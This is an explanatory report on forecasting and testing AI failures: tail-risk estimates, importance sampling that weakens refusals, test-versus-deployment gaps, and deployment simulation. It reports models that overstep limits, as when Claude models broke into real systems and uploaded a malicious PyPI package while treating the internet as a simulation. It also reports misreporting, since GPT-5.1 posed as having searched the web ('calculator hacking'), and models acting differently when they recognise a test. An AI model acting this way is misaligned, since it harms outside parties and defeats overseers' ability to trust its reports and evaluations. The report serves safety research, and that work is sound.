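A higher p gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, predicts a regular pattern among the highest scores. If they follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the theory's three standard forms, the share S of queries above a score ψ satisfies

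log S(ψ) = aψ + b

This is a straight line, with a negative slope a because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit it to the ten highest scores in the test. At the score that only one query in n reaches, S is 1/n, so log S is −log n. Solving for that score and converting it back into a probability gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Suppose, as an invented example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000), and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻² (1 in 100). The exponent halves from −4 to −2 as n grows from 100 to 1,000, and the straight line implies that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. One query in 10,000 should therefore reach 10⁻¹ (10%), and one in 100,000 should reach 10 to the power −0.5 (about 32%). In the formula, a is about −3.3 and b about −12. A test with one answer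 to each of 1,000 queries would probably find nothing, but the developer can expect some users to find a query that elicits the failure about a third of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues checked the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a Claude model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out instructions. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries as a test set to forecast the "worst-query risk", which is the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They did this for two Claude models, each before and after safety training.

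The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

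The researchers also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. This risk can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The forecasts of aggregate risk had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

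For most of this work, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any answers. But a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. When no test query had more than a 50% chance of eliciting such an answer but a later query did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

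The method also worked on ordinary instructions that were not written to cause trouble. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in a real task.

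The researchers tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 queries to about 100,000. Forecasting from 10,000 tests to a day with 100 million conversations would span four orders of magnitude. The researchers expect the line to continue, but checking it at that scale would be too expensive. The line is also fitted to only ten queries, so an unusual test set can change its slope a lot.

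### Measuring very small probabilities

Forecasts of this kind need accurate elicitation probabilities, which are slow to estimate by repeated sampling. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, a tester has to generate tens of thousands of answers to measure its frequency with any accuracy. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) present a faster method that does not depend on a fixed sentence.

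Checking only one answer per request can miss many failures. In one study, researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 varied answers to each request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

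Another AI model judged the answers, and with so many answers even a very accurate judge can inflate the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that such errors do not explain most of Llama's result, although the judge may have made more mistakes with one model than with the other.

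The faster method is called importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse, which gives them an unsafe version that produces harmful answers often. They sample from this version and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated risk = (1/k) × the sum, over harmful answers, of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version)

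Here k is the total number of answers, including harmless ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each was 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, and all 200 count as 0.2. The estimate is therefore 0.2/1,000, which means that sampling the original model directly would produce one such answer in every 5,000 on average.

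If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, it will mostly give harmful answers that the original would hardly ever give. The researchers therefore tried altering the model by different amounts, blending the two versions, and having the unsafe version begin an answer and the original finish it. An automatic search then chose the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

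The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, which Angell and colleagues tested with 20 leading questions each on two of the models. It helped more with sycophancy, which was the rarer of the two in those tests.

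Small changes in wording made a large difference. The researchers had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that the model will refuse when other people word the same request differently.

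Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the risk from new queries. If a share F of test queries has an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were accurate when the researchers used 30% of the 7,725 rephrased requests to predict the risk from the rest. But because they split the requests at random, many of the new queries were probably rewordings of requests already in the test. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any threshold above the highest value in the test, because F is then 1. Forecasting a query worse than any in the test requires an extrapolation such as the Gumbel-tail method, which Angell and colleagues suggest improving with their estimates.

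Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models. The experiments covered single answers from small models that do not reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to reasoning models and long conversations, but have not tested these extensions. For conversations, they would also need a realistic simulation of user replies.

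### Behaviours and inputs that the tests leave out

All these methods require deciding in advance which behaviour counts as a failure. Without a sycophancy test, OpenAI could not have estimated how often GPT-4o flattered people, however many answers it sampled.

The methods also cannot correct for differences between the kinds of inputs in the test and those in use. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and later queries from the same source, as did Angell and colleagues. Kaur shows that a clean result places no limit on the failure rate in use if the inputs that cause the failure are almost absent from the test but common in use. If the hospital's assistant had copied every dose correctly in 2,000 notes from English-speaking hospitals, the upper bound of 0.15% would apply only to notes like those.

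## Checking whether test inputs and testers resemble real use

The hospital's test set of English notes is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the mix of inputs in a test and the mix in real use.

### How the mix of uses changes the failure rate

A model's overall failure rate is an average over the different kinds of use, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall failure rate = the sum, over all kinds of use, of (share of use × failure rate in that kind)

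Suppose, as an invented example, that a chat assistant fails in 0.1% of short chats and 2% of long ones. If 90% of the test chats are short, the test gives a failure rate of

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

If only 60% of real chats are short, the rate in use is

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%

The model is the same in testing and in real use, but users run into three times as many failures as predicted from the test, almost all of them in long chats.

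A developer who knows what shares of real chats are short and long can correct the estimate by scoring the two kinds separately and weighting the results by those shares. This works only if the test includes enough chats of each kind. In a set of 1,000 chats with the 90/10 mix, only 100 are long, and there is a 13% chance that none of them fails. If none does, the corrected estimate would be about 0.06%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected one. Testing 500 chats of each kind and then weighting the results is safer.

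Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) chose their cases similarly in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. From the health records of more than two million adults in north-west England, they deliberately picked patients with a wide range of medical complexity and medication risk. The final sample had 277 patients. They describe 45 cases that cover every failure they found. A sample like this is good for discovering how a system fails, but it must be weighted to estimate the failure rate among all patients.

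Weighting can't correct for a kind of use that the test leaves out, because there is no failure rate to weight. If 5% of real chats are by voice and nobody has tested voice, failures there could add anything from zero to five percentage points to the overall failure rate. Weighting also assumes that, within each kind of use, the model fails as often in real life as in the test. Test chats of 30 messages may be a poor guide to real ones of 300, even if the developer counts both as long.

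### Differences between test inputs and real inputs

Conversation length is one of the easiest differences to check. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happened. A developer can compare the lengths of test conversations with those of real ones, paying particular attention to the longest, because the average lengths can match even if the test has no very long conversations.

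Many assistants also store information about a user and use it in later conversations. A test that starts with an empty account leaves this out. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general effect. Memory may also lengthen conversations. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper on the voice agent that the US company Hippocratic AI uses to phone patients, reports that calls lasted about two and a half minutes longer for each additional reference to an earlier call. Longer calls also leave more time for such references, so memory may not be the whole cause. To test the assistant in the example of the two sisters, a developer would need an account containing several weeks of one-sided complaints.

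A change of language can weaken a model's safeguards as well as its accuracy. Bengio and colleagues note that people can sometimes get round them by writing in a language that is uncommon in the model's training data. Spoken input adds errors when software transcribes it for the model. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* reports that speech recognition software can mistake the Spanish "sí" for the English letter C, which matters if the patient is confirming a dose. General-purpose speech recognition for Arabic often gets more than 30% of the words in medicine names wrong. A developer who tests only typed Arabic would miss these errors.

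The software around a model can also change its behaviour. One example is a scaffold, a program that lets a model work through a task in several steps, often with tools such as a web browser. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The size of the difference couldn't be predicted from one format alone, and some models were about ten times as vulnerable as others to a change of set-up. A developer therefore can't apply a correction from one model to another. The paper recommends testing a model in every set-up in which people will use it.

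Hippocratic AI's audits of live calls show that many faults can come from outside the model. Reviewers checked the forms that the voice agent had filled in during a random 2.5% of calls. Of the errors they found, 60% came from speech recognition or the surrounding software, including cases where nobody had set up the form-filling feature, and 40% came from the form-filling model itself. The errors were rare, affecting about one call in 200, but a test of the model alone would have missed most of their causes.

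Some uses become common only after release. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less a year earlier. A test set that matched real use in 2024 would have contained too few such requests a year later. Developers need to periodically remeasure how common each use is, and some also replay recent conversations with a new model before releasing it.

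### Emotional messages and models that sound warm

People who ask for personal advice often write about their feelings, but most test questions don't mention any. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the study of warm-sounding models that Bengio and colleagues cite, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how much this matters. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone without changing their content, then trained five models on the result. They gave the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. To some questions they added a sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer.

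On plain questions, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than those of the original models. This is less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's summary, but still a large increase, since the original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. A tester who used only plain questions would therefore have underestimated the increase in errors for sad users by more than a third.

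The warm models were also more likely to agree with users who stated a false belief. To check that the warm tone, rather than the extra training, was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style. These cold versions made about as many errors as the original models, or fewer. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

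The benchmark scores that held steady were for school mathematics (GSM8K), refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench) and general knowledge (MMLU), apart from an 8.6-point drop in general knowledge for the smallest model. But the questions that exposed the errors also came from widely used test sets, so a developer who had run those sets on the warm version would have noticed a decline, even without sad messages. This is a reason not to rely on a few benchmarks or assume that a change of tone leaves accuracy unchanged. Businesses that build companion apps often retrain a model after its developer has tested it, so they would need to repeat the factual tests themselves.

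Ibrahim and colleagues note that their experiments may overstate the risk if few real messages combine a factual question with a personal disclosure. They measured the failure rates in the formula but not the shares of use.

### Users whom the testers did not anticipate

A test can match real use in topic, language and length and still produce a wrong result because real users behave differently from testers. The clearest evidence is a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

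The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions that had led them to it. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

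When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

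The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The first was during the conversations. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete message. In seven of those, the user supplied more symptoms later. The second was when people wrote their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of the suggestions were correct. The conditions people wrote down were correct 39% of the time, so people were not much good at picking out the correct suggestions.

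The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A doctor is expected to ask about missing symptoms and to make clear which possibility is urgent. An AI medical assistant could do the same, so it may be partly to blame when someone ignores its correct suggestion. Whoever is to blame, the result for the patient depends on the whole conversation, which a test of medical knowledge does not measure. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

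Weighting the results by topic would not have predicted the change in failure rate, because the topics were identical. The rate changed because ordinary people, rather than doctors, were describing the symptoms.

The study is limited because its participants were acting out a written case. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or be too frightened to describe it well. The data are also from the autumn of 2024, and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better too. Sumant Ranji, a physician who reviewed research on medical triage in UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, similarly finds that models do well with a classic case presentation but may be unsafe with incomplete or unstructured information. He adds that ChatGPT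 Health, a more recent product, misjudged medical emergencies.

### What the study of 300,000 medical calls tested

Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 300,000 medical interactions that is weaker evidence of a gap between tests and use than their description suggests. The study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (2025), covers four successive versions of Hippocratic AI's voice agent, which explains care plans and makes follow-up calls but does not diagnose. More than 6,000 US nurses and physicians evaluated the calls.

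Hippocratic AI's *Clinical Research* page describes the calls in its evaluation as "real patient calls". However, the company's later paper, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, places the evaluation before real-world deployment. Clinicians talked to the agent and flagged anything that worried them. Specially trained nurses reviewed what the clinicians flagged, and physicians decided the difficult cases. The study was therefore a very large laboratory evaluation with human testers.

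As the company fixed the errors that the clinicians had found in this laboratory evaluation, the share of calls with correct advice rose from about 80% in the first version to 99.38% in the fourth. The exact figures are less certain, since the company's two papers give different results for the second version (96.79% and 93.23%). The company also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Bhimani (2025), its chief medical officer, claimed when announcing the study that its methods allow more than 95% of patient calls to run on "auto-pilot".

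The later paper reports no advice with a risk of severe harm in the final version. Its margin of error for correct advice implies that clinicians tested that version in roughly 60,000 calls. By the rule of three, finding no severe errors in that many calls puts the upper bound on their rate at about one in 20,000 calls. This bound applies only to callers who resemble the testers. Nurses know which symptoms and medicines to mention, unlike many participants in the study by Bean and colleagues.

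### How far better tests can narrow the gap

Many of these differences are faults of particular tests, which developers can correct by writing longer conversations, adding languages, switching on the tools that customers use and recruiting testers without medical training. Human testers are slow and expensive, though, so researchers increasingly have another language model play the user.

Simulated users reveal problems that exam questions miss. In an evaluation called CRAFT-MD, which Harvard Medical School described in January 2025, four models did well on exam-style medical questions but worse in conversations with a simulated patient. *MedPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) used more detailed simulated patients, with medical records, memories and emotions. It tested nine models in 7,097 conversations with 366 of these patients, and a panel of AI judges scored the conversations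 on 105 points, including treatment safety and communication. Few developers could afford to hire people for so many conversations each time they changed a model.

Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated users behave like real ones by repeating their experiment with a language model in place of each participant. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with 94.9% for the models alone. This drop was a little more than half of the one seen with real people, so the simulation was useful as a rough warning that conversation would make results worse, but it underestimated how much.

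Simulating users was much less useful for finding out where things would go wrong. When simulated users scored ten points higher on choice of action in one scenario than in another, real users scored only two or three points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, the simulated users' scores had no relationship to the real users' scores. The simulated users were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people varied.

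These simulated patients were fairly basic, with a model given the scenario and told to act as the patient. More elaborate ones, like those in *MedPI*, may behave more like real people. A developer can check by running the same scenarios with a few hundred people and seeing whether the failures match those found with simulated users. Until then, a good score with simulated users is weak evidence that real users will be safe.

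Field trials avoid the problem by having people use an AI application under ordinary conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes them in its ARIA programme, which also examines applications through model testing and red teaming.

A trial in working clinics can expose faults outside the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a ten-week study of AI Consult, a tool that shows clinicians a red alert when it detects a possible error. The tool also ran in the comparison group with its alerts hidden from clinicians, so the researchers could check afterwards what it would have flagged. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven in the AI group and five in the comparison group. In three of the five comparison-group cases, a hidden red alert might have prevented the error if the clinician had seen and followed it. In one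 case in the AI group, the researchers could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because the program did not display them reliably early in the study. A test of the model's medical judgment would have missed this display fault and counted the alerts as successes.

The tool's advice did not create a new risk in any of the 12 reports, but there were too few reports to show whether the tool made serious errors more or less common. A field trial has to be small enough to supervise, so it can find only fairly frequent failures. Ten weeks is also too short to observe habits that take months to form or uses nobody has thought of yet.

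## Testing a model on real conversations before release

A test with realistic inputs and testers can still mislead if the model recognizes that it is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize, or its tendency to reason, that someone is testing it. It makes a good result weaker evidence of how the model behaves in general, because the model may behave well only when it concludes that it is being tested.

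### Models that recognise tests

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), all at OpenAI, measured the evaluation awareness of GPT-5.2. They compared about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations with transcripts of conventional tests. Some of the tests are designed to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions, or reward hacking, in which it gets a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. Others measure ability in mathematics or programming.

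For one measure, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as coming from a test or from ordinary use. For two others, automatic monitors checked the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. One monitor flagged statements that someone was testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The other flagged any reasoning about the oversight process, such as what a grader might want to see.

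| Source of transcripts | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoned about an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

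The first column measures only whether the model can recognise a test. A model that recognises a mathematics exam may not behave any differently, and may not have considered whether it was being tested until someone asked. In the other two columns, the model raised the possibility unprompted, but part of the gap between them probably reflects the subject matter. Tests for scheming involve rules and supervision, while a request for a recipe gives the model no reason to think about either.

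The researchers also had a monitor model rate, from 0 to 100, how far reasoning about oversight had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The average was 50.5 in the tests for scheming and 72.7 in those for reward hacking, compared with 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings suggest that awareness of being tested affects what the model does in a test. But they are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, and cannot establish how GPT-5.2 would have behaved if it had not suspected a test. Establishing that requires an experiment that changes only the cues that a task is a test. OpenAI writes on its alignment research blog that awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests, and cites work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own model o3.

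Newer models still have this problem. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. Astra rarely misbehaved in the tests, but according to Transformer, Apollo concluded that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way.

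### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

A model can also make the opposite mistake of treating real systems as part of a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to attack a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the model access to the real internet.

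The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which preceded Mythos 5.1. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as an elaborate simulation.

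Anthropic checked whether the signs that the system was real had been too faint for the model to recognise. It showed the output of each of the model's actions, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the system was real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but discounted it while pursuing its task.

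Anthropic also tested whether the model would behave differently if it recognised that the target might be real. It returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, added evidence that the target was real, and let the model continue. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before. It refrained from uploading the package to PyPI only when given explicit notice that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

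Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

In July Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' belief that everything was simulated. It now considers their reasoning biased towards conclusions that let them continue the task. It suggests training may contribute, because many training environments are simulations and models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This is the company's assessment of its own models, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

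Anthropic had seen no warning of behaviour this serious in its audits before release. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built one. In this simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do to a system they believed was real. Since evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, a developer can't correct for it by adjusting the score in one direction.

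### How deployment simulation works

One way to remove most of the cues is to test a model on messages that real users have already sent. Deployment simulation replays the openings of real conversations with an unreleased model and examines its next answer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents it as an addition to conventional tests. The method has five steps:

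1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automatic audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer has not seen before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the AI graders that detect each kind, and counts how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
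5. After release, the same graders score a sample of the new model's real conversations. The developer checks whether it overlooked an important kind of misbehaviour, whether it correctly predicted which kinds would become more or less common, and how close the forecast rates were.

Because the sample is random, its mix of conversations matches recent use, except for any conversations the developer leaves out. Nobody has to decide how much of the test should be long chats or medical questions. Covering more situations takes only more computing, whereas a conventional test needs someone to write new questions.

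GPT-5.2 gave little sign of recognising replayed conversations as tests. The detector labelled 5.12% of them as tests, slightly fewer than the 5.38% for real conversations. The model reasoned about an alignment test in 0.007% of them and about oversight in 0.076%, both slightly below the rates in real use. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model would be continuing a different model's conversations, and the unfamiliar style of the earlier answers could hint that it is being tested.

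The method examines only one new answer per conversation. OpenAI found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but a single answer cannot reveal a fault that builds up over many of the new model's answers. In the example of the two sisters, a replay could show how the new model responds after four weeks of the old model's sympathetic replies, but not whether the new model's own replies would have drifted in the same direction.

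### Comparing the forecasts with real use

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the behaviour of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer, by replaying conversations with the model before each one. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment and false claims of having finished a task.

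The simulation was compared with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had already led models to misbehave. The set covers only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. For this kind of content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on the prompts, so they gave no prediction.

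A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the 92% overstates how reliable the forecasts would have seemed at the time. Across all 27 forecasts of disallowed content, including those where little changed, the simulation got the direction right in 20 cases (74%) and the Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%). It is more practical to judge the simulation by its forecasts of large changes. In the published figures, it forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in ten.

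The forecast rates were usually close to the real ones, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For example, if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a straight line.

A correlation this high is easy to achieve, because some faults are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 produced extremist content in about 5 of every 100,000 answers and fabricated facts in about 322. Any method that can tell common faults from rare ones will produce a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the observed rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

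The assumption that nothing would change was therefore a strong baseline for the simulation. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than this baseline, but the results did not support it. The forecasts were closer to the actual rates in 11 of the 20 categories but were no more accurate on average. They did better on larger changes, where accuracy mattered more. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the forecasts were closer than the baseline in eight of those.

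The timing of the forecasts also affects how strong they are as evidence. The researchers produced the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026, but replaced them in April after improving the simulation. People were already using the model by then, although nobody on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, the researchers corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made their method look worse.

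OpenAI has also begun to publish forecasts when it releases a model. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of answers would comply with the company's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 answers. The later study measured 63 per 100,000, though OpenAI had changed the simulation since the forecast. In April OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5 in the same way.

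OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, the share of answers with disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, and the share with disallowed mental health content would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only statistically significant changes, but OpenAI used a lenient threshold and did not correct for checking many categories, so one of them could be due to chance. OpenAI also wrote that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its forecasts has to keep the old measurement running long enough to complete the fifth step.

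### Calculator hacking

A fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking gives the best evidence that replayed conversations can reveal something new. It also led to the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Suppose someone asks what train tickets for a family of four will cost. The model takes a price from memory, uses the browser tool to multiply it by four, and answers as if it had looked up the fare. The total may be correct, and a user who sees that the model opened its browser has little reason to doubt it.

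OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. The researchers later took conversations from before the release, had GPT-5.1 write new answers, and ran their automatic audit on those answers. The audit found calculator hacking, so it would have found it before release if OpenAI had run it then. Ordinary messages were enough to bring out the behaviour in the new model, so the old conversations did not need to contain it.

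Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so the audit has been tested on only one case, which it found. It was also an easy case, since calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour OpenAI reports measuring. The audit may still miss a behaviour that is a hundred times rarer.

By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was on OpenAI's list, and the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a drop of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled. Assuming no change would therefore have produced a smaller error than the simulation did.

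To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4 itself. Because both the model and the conversations matched real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated setting. That setting caused most of the largest errors, apparently including this one. Simulating it perfectly would have reduced the largest error in any category to a factor of about 2.5.

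The researchers suspect the main reason was that they generated the answers with different software from the real product, which they have since corrected. They do not explain why calculator hacking was affected so much more than other faults. Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses a browser, so an unrealistic browser could plausibly hide it. In July OpenAI reported that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave rates of disallowed content within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones in the median case. This does not establish that the improved simulation would forecast calculator hacking correctly.

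### Simulated tools

Tools make testing even harder when a model works as an agent. A programming agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, change them or contact other computers. Recreating everything those tools touched is often impossible. Running an unreleased model on live systems would be dangerous, because it could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools. When the model being tested gives a command, the simulator writes the result that the command would probably have produced. They took about 120,000 programming sessions between OpenAI staff and GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 continue them with simulated tools. They then showed a separate model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one.

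With a basic stand-in, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the stand-in several kinds of help:

- the record of the original session, so that the same command could get the same result
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a database of past commands and their results
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

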